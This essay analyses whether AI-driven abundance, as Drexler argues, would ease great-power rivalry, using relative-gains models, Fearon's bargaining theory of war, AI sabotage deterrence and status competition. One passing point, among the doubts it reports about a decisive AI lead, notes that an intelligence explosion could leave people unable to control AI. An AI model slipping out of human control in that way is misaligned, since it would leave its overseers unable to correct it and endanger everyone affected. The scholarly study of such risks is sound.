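Expectations can also make conflict more likely. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the technology organisation Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, argues that a state has a reason to strike first if it believes a rival will soon have an AI able to take over the world. The danger would exist even if such an AI were impossible to build, as long as people believed it was possible.

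## The view that states seek relative power

In his calculation, Drexler assumes that each party compares what a deal would give it with what it has now. Realist scholars of international relations think a state must also compare itself with its rival, because a richer rival can buy more weapons. If they are right, B might refuse 100 units out of 1,000 even though it started with half a unit.

### Why a richer rival can be a threat

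In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) bases the realist case on five assumptions. States have no authority above them, which realists call anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. Every state has some ability to attack others. No state can be certain what another intends, and intentions can change quickly. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. No single assumption implies that states will be aggressive, but together they give each state reason to fear the others, rely on itself and want more power than its rivals.

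This argument holds even if A and B both want only to be left alone. B still can't know what A's government will want in ten years, when A may have 900 units to spend on its armed forces. Mearsheimer contrasts this with an ordinary market, because a state that misjudges a rival can cease to exist, while a company that misjudges a competitor loses money.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that insecure states considering a deal have to ask who will gain more, not just whether both sides will gain. He later wrote that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states protect themselves but had left anarchy, the absence of a world government, in place. A realist would expect abundance to leave anarchy in place too, since great wealth doesn't create a world government.

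Mearsheimer writes that states concerned with absolute gains need only make sure that the pie is growing and that they get some of the growth. This is close to how Drexler hopes rivals will think. States concerned with relative gains also care how the pie is divided, and Mearsheimer believes this concern comes first.

Realists disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks each state would ideally dominate the rest. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), argues that states have the more defensive aim of preventing others from gaining on them. The kind of state Grieco describes could accept an equal split of 1,000 units without regret. The kind Mearsheimer describes might accept it too, but would keep looking for a chance to get ahead.

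Both men allow for some cooperation. Mearsheimer points to the arms control agreements of the Cold War as deals between rivals that roughly reflected the balance of power. He also notes that Europe's great powers cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 but still went to war.

### Putting a number on the concern

Grieco proposed a formula for how a state values a deal, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines in detail:

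*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

*V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. If *k* is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. If *k* is 1, each unit of the partner's lead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco thought *k* was above zero even between allies.

Suppose A and B again start with half a unit each, and a deal gives A 55% of the new total and B 45%. If the total grows by half, to 1.5 units, A gains 0.325 and B gains 0.175. B accepts if its gain is more than *k* times the 0.15 gap between the two gains, so *k* must be below about 1.2. If the total grows to 1,000 units, A gains 549.5 and B gains 449.5. The gap is then 100, and B accepts if *k* is below about 4.5.

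| Total | B's gain at 55/45 | A's extra gain at 55/45 | Highest *k* at which B accepts 55/45 | Highest *k* at which B accepts 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 1.17 | none (B loses outright) |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 44.5 | 10 | 4.45 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 449.5 | 100 | 4.50 | 0.12 |

Growth makes B more willing to accept, but most of the effect comes with the first tenfold rise, and the limit never exceeds 4.5 for a 55/45 split. Once the starting holdings are negligible, B's gain and A's lead both grow in proportion to the total, so the limit is B's share divided by the gap between the shares (0.45 / 0.10). For a 90/10 split, it is 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125.

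This is a serious problem for the more unequal part of Drexler's Paretotopia. In his model, a 90/10 split leaves both parties better off at any total above 5 units. In Grieco's model, a state with a *k* of only 0.2 refuses that split no matter how large the total becomes. If B cares only about its share, any deal that takes it from 50% to 45% is a loss, however much the total grows.

But the ceiling depends on measuring the gap in units of resources. If B instead uses the logarithmic scale from Drexler's model for both its own gain and A's lead, A's lead at a 55/45 split is worth 0.20 at any total. B's own gain rises from 0.30 at 1.5 units to 6.80 at 1,000, so the highest acceptable *k* rises from 1.5 to about 34. For a 90/10 split, it reaches 2.4 at 1,000 units. This scale makes some military sense, because the outcome of a war often depends on the ratio between two forces, which doesn't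 change if both grow by the same proportion.

In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer's theory conflicts with basic economics, including the law of diminishing marginal utility. If that law applies to power as well as wealth, a state that is already fairly safe should give up less and less for additional safety. But a state that puts survival before everything else would not accept a military disadvantage for any amount of wealth, so the logarithmic version supports Drexler's case only for governments that would.

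Lieshout, who accepts the basic realist assumptions, finds two other faults. One is that Grieco describes states as turning down large gains if their partners would gain more, but under the formula they can accept such gains. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60. With a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because this is positive, the state accepts.

His more important criticism is that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state threatened with destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The same could be true in AI. With a *k* of 0.5, B scores a 90/10 split of 1,000 units at about −300, and would refuse it if refusing left things as they are now. If refusing meant a race that left A with 999 units and B with 1, B would score refusal at about −500, so it should take the deal.

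### Three replies to the realists

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among several. Suppose ten states hold 1 unit each, and a deal raises A's holdings by 10% and B's by 20%. A falls behind B, but its share of the world's total rises from 10% to 10.7% because the other eight gain nothing. If A and B were the only states, the same deal would cut A's share from 50% to 47.8%. Grieco objected to some of Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal answered with a further proof that didn't rely on those assumptions.

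The contest over advanced AI is close to the two-state case, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Snidal allowed that relative gains might matter when a few states are central. His argument also suggests a less attractive kind of cooperation, in which the two countries find it easier to reach a deal because both would gain on the rest of the world.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than their preferences. A rival's larger gain is dangerous if the rival can use it to win something by force. Where war would be too damaging to be worth fighting, the same state can concentrate on its own gain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, draws the lesson that how much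 states care about relative gains is an effect to be explained, not a fixed fact about them. The essay also criticises the standard defence of cooperation, that rivals who meet repeatedly will learn to restrain themselves, on the grounds that they may not meet again if one side can eliminate the other.

On this view, *k* depends on weapons and defences, and AI could raise or lower it. Suppose B's *k* is 1 today, so B would accept a 55/45 split even if the total grew only by half. If AI multiplied the total a thousandfold but also made a surprise attack much easier, raising *k* to 5, B would refuse the same split.

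Drexler hopes to move *k* in the other direction by breaking the link between wealth and threat. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he claims that rivals with unequal resources can achieve defensive stability, so B could protect itself with 100 units against a neighbour with 900. That would give a realist much less reason to worry about an unequal split. If the claim is wrong, however, abundance leaves B richer but possibly less safe.

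Mearsheimer dismissed Snidal's and Powell's criticisms as "essentially realist arguments" because neither explained how international institutions might help (quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*). That seems fair, but it doesn't weaken Drexler's argument, since he can accept the realists' account of fear and try to change the conditions that produce it. Keohane and Martin (1995) did defend institutions in a reply to Mearsheimer, arguing that they could supply information and make promises more credible. This answers a different worry of Mearsheimer's, that a state might cheat on an agreement and gain a military lead before anyone noticed.

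### Could AI give one state a decisive lead?

The realist case is strongest if advanced AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring such an advantage, then dispute it. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. According to the argument, such systems could do most or all work, and large groups of them could greatly speed up economic growth and research. The country that controlled them could then turn its economic and technological lead into a military one.

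A small lead might be enough if AI takes over AI research and each advance brings the next one sooner, a process called an intelligence explosion. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast before the laggard reached that stage, a seven-month lead like the recent American one would give the leader nearly six years' worth of advances at the earlier pace.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. For a state that believes a decisive advantage is possible, *k* is effectively enormous, because a rival that gets far enough ahead could take back anything it agreed to share.

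Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. The argument seems to imagine a level of capability that gives its owner power over everyone below it. But AI may improve gradually, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a wide gap, and they give several reasons why it might not get one:

- Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a laggard can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's.
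- Spies can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can stop the best-resourced states, people generally put AI companies at two or three.
- A country that expects to lose can sabotage data centres or attack them with missiles.
- An intelligence explosion would make it more likely that people lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

They also report the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons, which AI might not deliver quickly while progress in robotics is slow. Figures in an opinion essay by Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, support this. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon planned in December 2025 to reach 300,000 a year by 2027. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American one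 covers only military drones. Even so, the United States has the better AI models but is far behind in a weapon that Ferguson considers central to future wars.

His essay also partly supports the realist view. He argues that high-volume commercial markets increasingly drive military as well as economic performance, and that AI strongly favours major powers over smaller ones. A country that sells millions of cheap drones to hobbyists and farmers can learn to make millions for its army. Realists expect wealth to become a threat in this way, and it would be hard to write an agreement that separates the wealth from the threat.

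Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their doubts is conclusive. For example, AI might help companies secure their models against theft. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American ones since the paper was written, which is consistent with these doubts. But the strongest American models did much better than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack, so the American lead may be larger in skills with military uses than it is overall. OpenAI's heavy use of AI agents in its own research also makes an intelligence explosion seem more plausible than it did in 2025. A decisive advantage is far from certain, but a government could reasonably think it likely enough to worry about.

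### Which kind of gain do governments pursue?

American officials often talk about AI in relative terms. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI first. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. But it is easy to talk this way without acting on it, and such talk can serve other purposes. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, companies such as OpenAI have invoked the race with China when arguing against regulation.

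Export controls on AI chips are better evidence, because blocking a sale means lost revenue for an American company and a lost absolute gain for the American economy. A government that cared only about absolute gains would have no reason to block a profitable sale. As an illustration, suppose a sale would be worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China. By Grieco's formula, the United States should allow it if *k* is below 0.5 (10 / 20) and block it if *k* is higher. The controls also target a product with obvious military uses, which fits Powell's view that states worry about relative gains where a rival could turn them into force.

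In 2026 American curbs also threatened the computing power that Chinese companies use overseas. Ferguson thinks that controls have long failed, partly because American and European companies undermined them, and that China now has an AI industry that can sustain itself. That verdict looks too strong, given how much Moonshot expects a complete loss of overseas computing to slow its releases. But the realist account treats each state as a single actor, and some American companies have preferred to sell to a rival that their government has tried to hold back.

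The evidence on China is thinner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investment showed that it was racing for AGI. They add that many leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and that talent still moves between countries. Governments determined to deny rivals every advantage would probably stop both. China could still want to match American power without believing in AGI, so these observations are stronger evidence against a race for AGI than against concern for relative gains.

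Some people have proposed that the United States give up its export controls in return for an AI safety treaty with China. Under Grieco's formula, a government with a moderate *k* could accept this trade if the treaty made it safe enough. Ferguson thinks the trade is unwise because either side could hide software and training data, which would make compliance nearly impossible to verify.

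## Fear of decline, preventive attack and the defensive answer

Realists worry about what a rival could do with its gains. Other scholars of war focus more on timing, because a state that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland traced major wars to this fear of decline. The question for Drexler is whether a far richer future would ease the fear or make it worse.

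### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is always a peaceful division that both would prefer. Suppose A and B dispute 1 unit, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a tenth of the total. Fighting is then worth 0.54 to A on average and 0.36 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.54 and 0.64 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) concluded that rational states sometimes fail to find such a split for essentially two reasons.

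One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. If A and B each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.54 from war, and no division of 1 unit can give both that much. With 1,000 units each expects 540, so they still can't agree. AI could make such disagreements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A secret cyberattack could also leave a state confident in weapons that its rival has already compromised.

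Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it has grown strong enough to break it. If B will be much stronger in ten years, it may be unable to convince A that it will still respect today's division.

Fearon also considered whether wars start over prizes that rivals can't divide, but he found this explanation less convincing because rivals can usually trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are also a commitment problem. If two states toss a coin for a province, the loser can still fight instead of handing it over. Abundance would give rivals more to trade, though perhaps nothing that would settle a dispute over a holy place. It wouldn't stop them from bluffing or breaking promises.

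### When most of the prize lies in the future

A two-period example shows how abundance could make a commitment problem worse. A has a 60% chance of winning a war now. If it waits, B will grow stronger, and A will get only 30% of what there is to divide in the second period. A war now would decide who gets everything in both periods and destroy a tenth of it.

If each period is worth 1 unit, A should keep the peace. B can offer A up to all of the first period, and A can expect 0.3 in the second, for a total of up to 1.3. War is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.08, to A.

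If the second period is worth 1,000 units, peace is worth at most 301 to A, and war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 1,001, or about 541. If A values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, it now attacks. B can't prevent this with concessions, because it has only 1 unit to give today and nearly all the value arrives after A has become weak.

| Value of the second period | Most A can get from peace | A's average from war | Second-period share below which A attacks |
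|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.08 | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 5.94 | 49% |
| 100 | 31 | 54.5 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 301 | 541 | 54% |

When the two periods are equal, A attacks only if it expects its share to fall below 8%. With a thousandfold rise, an expected fall from 60% to 53% is enough. Most of the change again comes with the first tenfold rise, but here growth makes conflict more attractive.

Both would gain if B could bind itself to give A 55% of the second period. A would get up to 551 instead of 541, and B would get 450 instead of the 360 it would average from war. But A knows that B would be able to take 70% by then, so A would have little reason to trust the promise without some guarantee.

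*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) supports the same conclusion with a formal model of a rising and a declining power that may fight a trade war. A trade barrier wastes some of the gains, but it also makes the declining power less willing to attack, because there is less to win. Abundance would make it more willing to attack, because there would be more to win.

A state with logarithmic utility behaves differently. Suppose defeat would leave A with 0.1 units and victory would give it about 901. War is then worth 0.6 × ln(901) + 0.4 × ln(0.1), or 3.16, and peace is worth ln(301), or 5.71, so A keeps the peace. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above 88%.

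This result gives Drexler's argument little support, because abundance contributes almost nothing to it. If the second period were worth only 1 unit, the threshold would be 89%. A holds back in both cases because defeat would ruin it. If the winner instead took 90% of what survives the war, the loser would keep 10%, or about 90 units. War would then be worth 5.82 to A, slightly more than peace, so A would attack even with logarithmic utility.

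This simplified example assumes that A and B know the odds and the size of the future, that A decides only once, and that there are only two periods. Its most important assumption is that war destroys just a tenth of everything. If war destroyed half, which a nuclear war could easily do, even a state with linear values would keep the peace. The example is therefore a better guide to limited attacks, which a state might hope to carry out without starting a nuclear war.

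### Sabotage and pre-emption

In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, thought the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. His view is not government policy.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by missile strikes. If every state expected this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating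 attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Sabotage did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and these cases are only a rough guide to a contest between the United States and China, because either country could retaliate much harder than any of the targets could.

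Deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this would last. If AI companies became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and a small dispute could escalate very quickly.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects five papers on these dangers. In one, Karl Mueller notes that retaliation is a poor deterrent to an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, since it could welcome damage to both sides' AI programmes. He adds that the leading state can protect itself by hardening its data centres so that an attack would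 fail, or by leaving them exposed to reassure rivals that they could stop its progress if necessary, but it can't do both fully.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to think that neither power would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

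Fearon himself is more sceptical. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, without ever having tested the whole operation. The defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* also argues that Chinese dominance in AI wouldn't be an existential threat to the United States, partly because of American nuclear weapons.

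If Fearon is right, A's later share may never fall to 30%, because B couldn't safely use its new strength to take what A most wants to keep. That would remove much of the reason to attack. But nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government better than they protect its share of new industries or of resources in space, where much of the wealth from AI might be. Mueller also warns, much as the Foresight Institute does, that leaders could attack because they fear an AI-enabled first strike that is technically impossible.

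### The last scramble

Rivals may also compete for position just before abundance arrives, even if none of them wants a war. Suppose A has 1 unit of resources now and expects to get half of 1,000 units later. If A uses half a unit now to hoard chips or take control of a supplier, it can raise its later share to 51%, a gain of 10 units. If the later total were only 1 unit, the same move would gain 0.01 units, and A would have no reason to make it.

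Logarithmic utility doesn't prevent this, because A prefers more to less and ends up with 510.5 units in total instead of 501. But it does make A very careful about danger. If the move might wreck the expansion and leave A with only its remaining half unit, A should refuse once the chance of that exceeds about 0.3%. Abundance therefore encourages moves that only use up resources, but discourages those that risk destroying the expansion.

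Leaders may not know which moves are reckless. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Each step to secure chip supplies could look safe to the government taking it and threatening to its rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before advanced AI arrives and finds that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

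### Drexler's answer

Drexler accepts that fear of losing could lead to war. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he writes that "the very prospect of gaining confidence in winning" could be an existential risk, because the other side might respond with extreme measures. But he thinks uncertainty will usually prevent such confidence. AI that speeds up AI research makes sudden leaps more likely, and nobody knows which weapons and countermeasures it will lead to. States can't predict how uncertain they will be later, since a breakthrough in surveillance might expose a rival's work.

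In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives illustrative payoffs for two powers. Each gets 95 if both seek defensive stability, a condition in which each can protect itself without being able to overwhelm the other. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. With these payoffs, a power that can be sure of getting 95 should fight for domination only if it is more than 97.5% confident of winning.

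Drexler writes that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would choose cooperation, but his own numbers don't quite support this. If a power could be sure of dominating a cooperative rival, it would get 100 instead of the 95 from cooperating, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Effective defences would change the game. If a bid for domination had a 1 in 40 chance of ending in the bidder's defeat, its average payoff would fall to 95, and any greater risk would make this an assurance game. Drexler's argument therefore needs both abundance, which brings the value of sharing close to the value of winning, and defences, which make an attempt to win risky.

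Drexler's defensive proposal draws on Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and the weapons look alike, because a peaceful state can't protect itself without alarming its neighbours and may lose if it waits. It is mildest when defenders have the advantage and defensive weapons are easy to recognise. Drexler thinks advanced AI can strengthen defenders' position and make defensive weapons easier to identify.

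Structured transparency, which reveals agreed facts and keeps the rest secret, would help states tell weapons apart. For example, a sensor at a factory gate might report whether a long-range missile had left, but not what else the factory made. Both sides would have to trust the sensor's software, so Drexler strongly emphasizes AI's ability to write programs that people can prove secure.

Mass production would give defenders the advantage. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler calls "defense-dominant technologies" a misleading idea because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on a similar scale. Suppose it takes five interceptors to stop one missile. If each side builds equal numbers of both, the attacker wins. But if an agreement limits each side to 100 missiles and each has 10,000 interceptors, the defender can stop every missile even though the technology favours the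 attacker. Cheating also becomes harder, because a state would have to hide more than 1,900 extra missiles before any got through.

Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive in roughly this order:

1. Provably secure software, because AI is already speeding up coding and theorem proving.
2. Structured transparency, which requires trustworthy software.
3. Enormous productive capacity, which takes longer to develop than software or sensors.
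4. The ability to design, deploy and adapt new systems quickly and at scale, which requires that productive capacity.
5. Overwhelming deployment of verified defences, which depends on all of these.

He thinks faster AI progress could shorten the whole sequence but wouldn't change the order.

Drexler proposes a late pivot. Governments keep competing for now, because he considers it unrealistic to ask them to stop, while researchers and participants in unofficial talks between rivals prepare plans for a change of course. As the dangers mount, governments turn to those plans. Verification allows them to take their first cooperative steps, and they then shift military production to defence. The great powers keep their independence and some quarrels that no longer threaten their existence. Drexler thinks the change could take years, or perhaps only months.

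The late pivot partly answers the objection about a last scramble, because much of what states build while competing would remain useful. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies would have new work, so they would have less reason to resist. But factories that can switch from missiles to interceptors can presumably switch back, so inspectors would have to monitor what factories could make as well as existing weapons.

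### Can states tell defence from offence?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines one version of Drexler's idea, the "active shields" he proposed in the 1980s. These are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A shield might fire only after its sensors had detected an attack. Rivals would need to verify that the limits were real and that the owner wasn't secretly building replacements without them. The shields would also have to make up most of the owner's arsenal, since a state with enough ordinary weapons could attack with those.

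The shields would also have to resist deception. An owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have an incentive to negotiate for rules it secretly knew how to evade. Patell and Guest think geographic limits would be easier, because a missile that shuts down on entering foreign airspace only has to detect its location. They also think an imperfect shield could be valuable if it made a first strike likely to fail, which fits the small risk of failure needed in Drexler's payoffs.

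AI is harder to classify than a missile. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to give military AI distinct hardware or safety protocols, which would make it easier to recognise. Inspectors would still have to work out whether a military system was for attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that research on defence can help attackers.

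Producing more doesn't always help defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of greater investment on attack and defence varied widely between technologies. Missiles probably favour attackers. The paper adds that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Mass production of interceptors is therefore a poor guide to biological defence. Drexler suggests monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone from making a pandemic organism, which would require much more intrusive surveillance than counting missiles. He acknowledges that this raises dystopian prospects.

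Fearon expects peace because each side can destroy the other's cities, and an effective missile shield would take that ability away. Both sides might be safer if they finished their shields together, but if one finished a year early, it could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival would have a strong reason to act before then. Fearon also expects a state whose missiles no longer worked to look for other methods, such as smuggling nuclear weapons into the rival's territory in advance. Drexler's plan therefore requires closely coordinated deployment and verification that covers much more than missiles.

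Governments have failed to agree on much simpler inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete nuclear test ban was essentially about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Better sensors might have settled that dispute, which supports Drexler's case, but the talks also show how much states will give up to keep inspectors out.

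### Before the defences exist

Drexler lists verified defences last, after the enormous productive capacity that states could also use to make offensive weapons. The most dangerous gap in his plan is the interval between the two, when a state could be close to abundance, afraid of decline and still unprotected.

Drexler relies partly on uncertainty to restrain states until then, but uncertainty can also cause war. Sarah Kreps argues in her contribution to the collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress, and she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Uncertainty discourages war if leaders know how little they know, but encourages it if private information leaves each side confident of winning, as in Fearon's account. Transparency could correct such misjudgments, but it could also reveal that one side is about to pull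 decisively ahead. Drexler wants rivals to choose what to reveal so that they keep the kinds of uncertainty that make them cautious. Negotiators would have to agree on what to disclose without knowing what the hidden information would show.

Some protection is available sooner. Mueller points out that spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks would make AI systems safer without threatening anyone. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence should also continue to discourage large attacks. To reduce the remaining fear, Patell and Guest propose that the United States show in advance that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They think this would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. A rival that doubted either point would need less reassurance, and only until it caught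 up or the strategic situation changed in some other way.

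## Status, sacred values and the wish to dominate

Even if defences worked as well as Drexler hopes and no country had to fear attack, rivals might still compete for things that growth can't multiply. However rich the world becomes, only one country can rank first, Jerusalem will have only one Temple Mount, and nobody can give orders unless somebody else obeys.

### Rank and goods in fixed supply

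The economist Fred Hirsch (1976), in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership posts. He called the objects of these desires positional goods. Economists now mostly use the term for goods whose value depends on how they compare with what others have. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant something broader: scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. For example, nobody can make more paintings by dead masters, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists find it. People can therefore compete hard for such goods without caring about status.

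Suppose a town has ten houses by the sea and a hundred families who want one. The ten richest families get them. If every family becomes a thousand times richer, the same ten families get the same houses at a thousand times the price. Competition can also waste effort. If every candidate for a few top jobs studies for two more years, the number of jobs stays the same. Hirsch thought people would want more of these scarce goods once growth had met their basic needs. He expected disputes over distribution, which had mattered less while growth was making everyone better off, to return then.

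Fixed-supply goods can be added to Drexler's model. Suppose A and B divide these goods in proportion to their resources and value them logarithmically too. Taking 90% instead of half is still worth an extra 0.59 to A, but an equal split now brings A gains only on the goods that growth can multiply. If fixed-supply goods make up half of what A values, the risk of failure it would tolerate at 1,000 units rises from 8% to 15%. If they make up nine-tenths, it rises to 46%. So Drexler's argument can still hold when there is a good deal of positional competition, but not when that is nearly all people care about.

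It isn't clear that richer people care more about such goods. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, points out that price changes may cancel out the tendency Hirsch described, so there is no reason to assume in advance that richer societies will have more status-seeking. The essay *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that some goods are inherently limited in supply but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. The number of leadership posts, at least, is not completely fixed, since a growing economy can have more companies and so more people running them.

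To measure how much people care about relative position, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices, in a survey published in 1998. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the lower income and higher position. Far fewer chose to have less vacation time in order to have more than others.

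We can compare these answers with the logarithmic version of Grieco's formula, in which *k* measures concern about a rival's lead. Doubling one's income adds 0.69, but falling from twice what others earn to half of it is a loss of 1.39 in relative position. Choosing the lower income therefore implies a *k* above 0.5, but we can't tell how far above because the question offered only a doubling. At 1,000 units, B accepts a 90/10 split if its *k* is below about 2.4. A person with a *k* of 2.4 would give up the better position only if their income rose about 28-fold. I expect most people would accept a smaller rise, but the survey didn't test this, and the way people compare themselves with colleagues may be a poor guide to how governments behave.

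In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that unequal wealth can coexist with high living standards for everyone. A family that wants to stay ten times as rich as its neighbours can do so while the neighbours become rich too. This should reassure people who want to keep their rank, but it offers nothing to those who want to overtake them.

Status can also come from many separate rankings, each with its own leader. A village can have a best gardener, a best singer and a best chess player, and abundance would give people more time for all three. Countries, too, can seek a reputation in a particular field, as Norway has in humanitarian work. But this reduces conflict only if rivals are content to excel at different things, and the United States and China both want to lead in AI.

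### Do states fight over status?

*Fighting for Status* (Renshon, 2012) found that states with less status than their material capabilities warranted were far more likely to start military disputes, at almost every level of intensity. *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016) also presents evidence that states can gain status through conflict.

In a set of reviews of Renshon's later book, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), Joslyn Barnhart highlights his finding that starting a conflict raises a state's status almost as much as starting and winning one. A state might then have a reason to start a conflict that would bring it no wealth. However, she notes that dissatisfied states seem to choose fights they can easily win, which could explain part of the result.

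One of Renshon's cases is Germany before the First World War. In 1905 and 1911 it threatened war over Morocco, a country it had no interest in acquiring, because it wanted Britain and France to treat it as a world power. But Jack Levy points out in the same roundtable that Germany then abandoned its expensive naval race with Britain, so there was a limit to what it would spend on status.

Status and security are also hard to tell apart in what leaders say. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would have to take second place among the powers. Renshon thinks Russian leaders cared mostly about status, while Levy thinks they feared a loss of influence and a shift in the balance of power. The difference matters for Drexler's argument because better defences could have eased the fear Levy describes but wouldn't have restored Russia's rank.

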